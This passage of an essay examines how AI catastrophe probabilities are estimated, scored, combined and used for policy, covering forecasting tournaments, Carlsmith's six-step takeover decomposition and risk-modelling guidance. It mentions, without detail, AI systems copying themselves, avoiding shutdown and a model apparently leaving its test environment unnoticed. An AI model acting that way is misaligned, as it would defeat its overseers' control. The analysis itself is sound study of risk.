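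The Brier score is just as lenient towards people who dismiss rare events. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) shows that when an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of zero gets a better score on average than a forecast of 25%. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because a forecast of zero is refuted every time the event happens. He favours the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave it a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score. If the truth is 1% and Paul says 0.01%, his average penalty under the logarithmic score is almost four times what Ruth's would be for saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%.

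Narayanan and Kapoor think even this score is too weak. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

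That conclusion is too strong, because their two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, they would score identically on all events with probabilities above 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of these would concern events with probabilities below 1%. Comparing Ruth and Paul takes even fewer questions. If they forecast 300 independent rare events and none happens, the likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 in Paul's favour, which is another form of the rule of three.

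Earthquake forecasters have enough data to compare forecasts by scoring them. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines forecasts for 2,000 to 20,000 combinations of place, time and magnitude, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. It recommends checking in advance whether a score could distinguish two forecasts with the amount of data expected. Scores could not distinguish forecasts of human extinction caused by AI, because there is no series of similar events and nobody would survive to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

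Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, since forecasters who are unsure will choose the high end of their range to avoid a huge penalty. They clarify in a note that the score rewards giving the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true rate should answer about 0.5%, which is half the high figure and about 50 times the low one. Given that person's uncertainty, 0.5% is the chance of the event, so the answer isn't an exaggeration.

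Forecasters can instead be tested on earlier events that bear on the same question. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid for a day, and the worried person gives it 80%. If the attack happens, then by Bayes' rule the sceptic's estimate of extinction can rise to 1% at most, and the worried person's to 12.5%. They would still disagree about extinction, but the attack would have surprised the worried person much less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Success on these should increase trust in an extinction forecast only as far as those outcomes and extinction have the same causes, so the reference class problem remains in a milder form.

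### Reasons a government can give

The last premise is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the companies and users who benefit from such models. On this view, an official who imposes the ban has to explain why, and citing a good forecaster's estimate of 10% does not do that.

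Officials can give a probability alongside their evidence and arguments to show how strong they think these are, though the number explains nothing by itself. Words alone leave this unclear. Alexander points out that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that a space agency might plan differently in each case. Numbers can confuse people too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk of AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the word "optimist".

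A more serious problem is that a government that declines to act also relies on an estimate. Suppose a measure that would halve the risk is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2%. Officials who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if they never mention a number. The essay has a similar difficulty. It states that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about the probability of something unprecedented.

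Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the people who want to restrict freedom are the ones who must justify their estimates. This principle doesn't depend on the risk being low, so the objection doesn't refute it. But it is less clear which side the principle favours, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and could reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. The essay makes a good case against treating a published probability of extinction as a measurement, but it doesn't show that governments can do without judging how likely extinction is.

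### Ranges of probability

When a single probability would be too precise, a person can give a range. The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where the chances are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range does if people also prefer to bet on known chances, with red at exactly one third and blue anywhere from zero to two thirds.

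A range of probabilities can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold a precise probability and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members' estimates that AI systems are dangerous run from 1% to 20%. After an incident that is five times as likely if the systems are dangerous, the estimates run from about 5% to 56%. But a range from 0% to 100% stays the same whatever happens, because the members at 0% and 100% never change their estimates and the other members still fill every point in between. A person who claims to know nothing about the risk of AI therefore can't learn from evidence in either direction unless they first rule out the extremes.

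Alexander would assign a probability of 50% to an event about which he knew nothing. He gives the same answer for a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias and an unknown device with two outcomes. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and how much information lies behind it is a separate question. But the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Equal odds on "extinction" and "no extinction" give extinction 50%, while equal odds on "extinction by accident", "extinction by war" and "no extinction" give it 67%. Alexander makes much the same objection to people who list a hundred possible futures and conclude that extinction has a 1% chance. He also thinks that nobody is totally ignorant about AI.

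A range can settle a decision when everyone on the committee would choose the same way. Suppose it runs from 0.1% to 10%, and that the following measures are worth their costs only above a certain level of risk:

| Measure | Worth its cost if the risk is above | Verdict of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of serious incidents | 0.01% | Adopt |
| A halt to frontier development | 5% | Undecided |
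| A permanent ban on all AI research | 20% | Reject |

The thresholds are invented, but they show why people with very different estimates can agree on some measures and not on others. To settle the middle row, the committee needs another rule, such as acting on its most pessimistic member's estimate, and its decision will then depend mostly on which rule it chooses.

Using a range of probabilities can also lead someone to miss a sure gain over several choices. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0% to 100% may see no clear reason to accept either bet and refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees $5. Elga took this as an argument for precise probabilities. Other philosophers have answered that some decision rules for ranges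 forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged the point. A government that decides on AI measures one at a time could similarly reject each of them, even if they cover each other's weaknesses and would be worth adopting together.

Some people respond to Knightian uncertainty by holding back part of their confidence. They might give 5% to a catastrophe and 75% to no catastrophe, and leave 20% for whatever they have failed to understand. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* describes a discussion in which one person always sets aside more than 10% and assumes that the other does too. The other person's estimates then look absurdly confident, and the two argue about that instead of the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. According to the essay, this kept happening in a debate with Yudkowsky. Holding back confidence is a reasonable caution against relying on precise calculations,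 but it can't settle whether to halt or continue AI development, since nobody fully understands the consequences of either.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to report that missing part. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, what is the chance of rolling a star?

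You have seen three of the six sides, and one has a star and two are blank. The evidence in favour of a star is therefore 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The two figures differ because you don't know what is on the three unseen sides, and giving a single probability requires an assumption about them. Lohn assumes that they resemble the seen sides, which gives 1/3, or 33%. Laplace's rule would give 37%, and treating each unseen side as equally likely to be starred or blank would give 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't depend on this assumption.

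The method comes from a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Lohn explains it with the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. The accusation supports his guilt to degree 80%, but it does not support his innocence to degree 20%, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right person.

For AI, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers could reveal what experts disagree about. In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could see the evidence for a catastrophe as equally strong,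 and have 0.05% certainty that one will happen. The sceptics would then have 49.95% certainty that it won't, and the concerned group only 0.15%. The rest would be ignorance in both cases.

This example also shows a weakness in Lohn's method, which divides the certainty that a catastrophe will happen by the total certainty for and against it, so the amount of ignorance doesn't affect the result. The concerned group's 25% therefore depends entirely on how they split their 0.2% total certainty. People who were 99.8% ignorant would have little reason to report 25% instead of 50%, or to report any number. Lohn presents the example only as a mathematical possibility, and notes that the groups' stated reasons suggest they did disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe.

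The results also depend on how analysts combine the views of several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The remainder could be ignorance or evidence against, and there are several rules for combining the two:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's, which removes the conflict and rescales the rest | 4% | 4% |
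| Evidence against | Yager's, which counts the conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling, for experts who judged the same evidence | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. That is doubtful for AI, where most experts have read the same papers, so pooling usually seems more suitable. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that experts may be even worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, since they have had less practice. The brief is mainly meant to help people communicate more clearly, which it could do even if its numbers were no more accurate.

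The two extra questions are most useful for deciding what to study. If experts report a great deal of ignorance, tests and experiments may change their minds. If they report strong evidence on both sides, they need to compare how they interpret it. The answers cannot settle whether to halt development. Even if experts agreed on a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, a government that requires evidence of danger to intervene would let development continue, while one that requires evidence of safety would stop it.

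## How forecasters and experts make their estimates

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from one of two methods. In elicitation, researchers ask many people for a probability and combine the answers. In decomposition, someone splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the estimates. People dispute whether governments should use such numbers, but both methods now have a record to examine.

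### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. As the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, the participants were experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so participants also predicted what others would answer, which the organisers could check.

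The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, and that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule.

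Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would move someone from the superforecasters' estimate to the experts'. If the experts' estimate had depended on facts the superforecasters lacked, sharing those facts should have closed much of the gap. The groups more likely started from different priors, or disagreed about how much weight to give an argument that no data support.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because a person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability would also predict little harm at first and severe harm later. The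 participants' misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain this way.

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

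The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. So they disagreed partly about how soon things could go wrong, and evidence about the speed of AI progress can help to settle that question.

### What the early results show

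By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
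| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four results reflect the same wave of progress in language models, so together they favour the experts' view by a likelihood ratio much lower than the about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

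These results are also evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about whether AI will kill anyone. The experts expected fast progress in other fields too, and there they were too optimistic. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

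Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little change score well on such questions, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would recognise the start of something new. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

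The Institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. This supports neither the sceptics nor the worried. Short-term accuracy can show whose long-term view is better only if the two groups make different short-term predictions. The most worried participants' short-term predictions were typical.

### Forecasts of capability in 2026

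Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel when AI would outperform a strong professional at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

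These dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. The answer also depended on whether most panellists would agree that the system existed, which is not quite the same as whether it did.

This kind of wording has also confused the panel's organisers. One early question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. A panellist could be sure that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid progress" without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its description of the answers, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

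The panel's near-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert predicted that at the end of 2026, the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR had already measured just over three hours for a model from Anthropic on the same measure.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems that AI had found. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters were the most cautious, and the heads of AI companies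 came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by then.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, has been wrong in both directions. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. The group then began moving its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of AI that an AI company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.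 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little further change.

In November the group sharply revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

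The model gave this result such a low probability that there is reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's own contribution would be about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues kept their model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining ones gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on the same recent figures about work inside AI companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. But the shift toward earlier dates fits the wider record, in which most forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

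Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the same month that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other revisions made that month in response to the METR report, and the views of many sceptics. When several forecasters revise their estimates after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what is in the report.

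### From capability to catastrophe

None of those dates is a forecast of disaster. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs the probability of a catastrophe given each level of progress. The Institute asked its panel for exactly this in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's estimates were:

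| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two scenarios. Someone who accepts the panel's figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. If the events of 2026 raise the probability that person gives to rapid progress to 80%, their estimate of the risk triples to 8.4%, even though their view of how dangerous advanced AI is hasn't changed. Raising the estimate above 10%, the panel's figure for rapid progress, would require evidence about how such systems behave or how well people control them.

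The panellists agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested much sooner than their forecasts of one that large. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about one in six by then.

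Other people's estimates concern different outcomes. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. DiMolfetta (2026) reported for Nextgov/FCW on a survey of current and former American officials, nearly half of whom work or have worked for the Defense Department. Dozens of them put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. People could lose control of AI without anyone dying, so a 10% estimate for loss of control is compatible with a panellist's 2% estimate for mass death.

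### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known decomposition of AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. Carlsmith asked whether such systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave a probability to each of six steps, in each case assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

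| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
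| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%. To reach a different total, a critic would have to dispute at least one step in the table. Someone who gives the third step 80% instead of 40%, and accepts the rest, should double the total. Raising the last step would hardly change the total, because that step can go up by a twentieth at most.

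When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, small errors in each step can produce a large error in the result. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 80%, the overall probability is 26%. A cautious person who says 65% for each step gets 7.5%. None of the six answers looks unreasonable, but the result is less than a third of what it should be. People may understate the steps because they dislike giving high probabilities, or because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

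Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. Two steps towards catastrophe each have an 80% chance of happening if safety is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each has a 45% chance overall. If the first step happens, safety is probably hard, and the chance of the second rises to 72%. The chance of both is therefore 0.45 × 0.72, or about 32%. Anyone who estimates the second step without assuming that the first has happened will multiply 0.45 by 0.45 and get only about 20%.

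A chain can err in the other direction if its author overstates each step, and six answers of 90% still multiply to 53%. One check is to ask people for the total directly and compare it with the product of their answers for the steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates, a health economist, reports a survey that made this comparison using a version of Carlsmith's steps. The 42 respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, and the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The products may be lower in both cases because people understate the steps, but the direct answers may also include routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

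### What an average can hide

Bates was more interested in how multiplying six averages conceals the respondents' wide disagreement about some steps. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For example, if five steps are each at 60% and the sixth is at 1%, the total is below 0.1%. Raising the sixth step to 100% increases the total to only about 8%.

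Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the answers together. Repeating this 5,000 times produces a range of estimates of the risk. About half were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as a best single estimate.

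That figure is a geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each of n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. It gives much more weight to very low estimates than an ordinary average does. There are reasonable arguments for using it to combine the opinions of experts who have all considered the same question, but it is a poor guide to the chance of an event when we don't know which of several levels of risk is the true one.

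Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. In 1,000 worlds with the lower risk there would be one catastrophe on average, and in 1,000 with the higher risk there would be 200. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 201 in 2,000, or about 10%, which is the ordinary average of the two risks. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would expect to lose money. The ordinary average of Bates's simulated totals was 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

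Readers of the essay also objected to mixing one person's answers with another's. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. The optimist's overall probability is almost zero and the pessimist's is 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer picks each step's answer from one or the other at random, the average is only 2.8%. Most of the simulated chains combine answers into a view that neither person holds, and a few 20% answers are enough to make the overall probability very small. If the optimist were wrong about the first step, that would also be a reason to trust the optimist's other answers less.

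In reply, Bates found only modest correlations between most answers, and multiplied each respondent's answers together as a check. This raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%, nearly the 18.7% that the essay had set out to correct. Most of the fall to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average and from combining different respondents' answers.

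The essay is more persuasive about the spread. A 10% risk could mean that everyone agrees on 10%, or that most possible worlds are nearly safe and a few are extremely dangerous. A government would want to know which, because in the second case research that identified the dangerous worlds would be very valuable. In Bates's results, the most useful difference between the safe and dangerous worlds was whether people could stop a misbehaving system before it disempowered humanity. But the spread shows how opinions vary among 42 people, and it could misrepresent the real risk if they share a mistake.

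### When the argument may be wrong

Low estimates face a further difficulty, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they assume that their theory, model and arithmetic are sound. The chance that one of these is faulty may be far greater than one in a billion. With X for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound:

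P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the bound that Bishop and colleagues use for accidents, except that they put the worst credible failure rate in the last term. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. The overall risk then depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed:

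| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the first row, as in Bishop and colleagues' example, nearly all the risk comes from doubt about the argument. The row is not a prediction, because an unsound argument for safety leaves the question open and does not make the disaster likely. Most ideas about how an experiment might destroy the Earth are wrong, so the chance in the first column could be tiny even if the official argument fails.

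Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2003 safety review relied on the theory that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once, but nobody had observed this kind of evaporation, and some physicists questioned it. So in 2008 physicists published another argument that did not depend on evaporation. If colliders could make stable, dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would make them too, and black holes trapped in the densest stars would have destroyed those stars, which still exist.

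Adding a second argument is the right way to guard against a flaw in the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the two have nothing in common, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. If disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, this adds 1 in a billion to the total risk. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, here about how black holes form and grow, so the benefit is smaller. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg concluded that the existing reviews should not settle the question, not that the collider was dangerous.

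Doubt about whether an argument is sound matters much less for moderate estimates than for extreme ones. If Carlsmith's 5% estimate has a 10% chance of resting on a bad argument, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall risk is 6.5%. But if someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, with a 1% chance that their argument is wrong and a 5% risk if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. The same formula lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but who admits a 20% chance that it is unsound and would then put the risk at 5%, should give an overall estimate of about 81%.

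### Recent guidance on risk models

Engineers who model the risks of nuclear plants and aircraft have tools for several of these problems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting these tools to AI. They define risk modelling as both setting out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They find that published work on AI usually does only one of the two. Developers, for instance, measure what their models can do, but a risk estimate also depends on who would misuse the ability, what the target would be and which defences would hold.

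Several of the recommended methods address weaknesses in the simple chain. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back through every combination of failures that could cause it, so it can include more than one route. A Bayesian network records which factors make others more likely, as the difficulty of making AI safe does in the example above. Monte Carlo simulation, the kind of repeated random sampling that Bates used, carries the uncertainty about each step through to the result. Touzet and colleagues stress that the simulation has to account for the links between steps.

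Most of the inputs would still come from experts. Touzet and colleagues therefore want structured interviews, tests of how well the experts' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and openly stated uncertainty in the results. They also want modellers to revise their estimates as new test results and incidents come in. After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, modellers would change the probabilities of particular steps, such as a model leaving its test environment or its developer failing to notice, and a reader could trace the effect on the overall estimate.

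More careful modelling cannot remove doubt about whether the model is right. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each requires firm guarantees against certain events as well as probabilities. Engineers can give such guarantees when they have designed a system part by part and know why it works. Developers train today's AI models instead of designing them this way, and can explain little of what happens inside them, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety can be proved. Until such systems exist, estimates of the worst AI risks will depend on expert judgement more than a nuclear regulator would accept for a reactor.

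## How much evidence is enough to act

A government with only rough estimates of AI risk can make two mistakes. It can restrict AI development when there is no danger, giving up its benefits for nothing, or it can leave development alone when the danger is real and suffer a loss it could have reduced. With the same evidence, requiring stronger proof makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. How much evidence to require therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

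### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a measure against it, and r the share of the risk that the measure would remove. The measure cuts the expected loss from pL to (1 − r)pL, which saves prL. It is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the measure (L = 100, C = 1), and the measure would halve the risk (r = 0.5). The expected saving is then 50p, so the government should act if p is above 2%. Comparing the two mistakes gives the same answer. Acting when no catastrophe was coming wastes 1. Failing to act when one was coming gives up an expected saving of 50 to avoid a cost of 1, a net loss of 49. The second mistake is 49 times as bad, so the government should act unless the odds against a catastrophe are at least 49 to 1.

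More expensive measures need a higher probability of catastrophe to justify them. If L is 100 and the measure would halve the risk:

| Cost of the measure | Act if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 or more | Never |

The value of r matters as much as p, though people who argue about AI policy usually argue about p. If a measure that costs 1 would remove only 5% of the risk instead of 50%, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which would make r negative, so no value of p could justify the restrictions. People also disagree about whether L should include only the harm to those who die or also the loss of future generations who would never live. Counting future generations can make L so large that almost any measure passes, including measures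 against very far-fetched dangers.

The threshold also determines how much evidence would change a decision. Someone who starts at 0.5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to reach the 2% threshold. Someone who starts at 20% should drop the measure only after seeing evidence that is about 12 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The Hugging Face break-in seemed to deserve a ratio of about 2, which would change the decision only for people who started between about 1% and 2%, so it is not surprising if few people changed their minds about policy after it.

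### Whether scientists should set the standard

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot say only whether a claim is true and leave the consequences of being wrong to politicians, as many would prefer. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

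Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might go to children or to pet monkeys. Suppose it has a 1% chance of containing live virus. If using a bad batch is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good one, as it might be for children, the doctor should throw it away. If it is only 10 times as bad, as it might be for monkeys, the vet should use it. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet.

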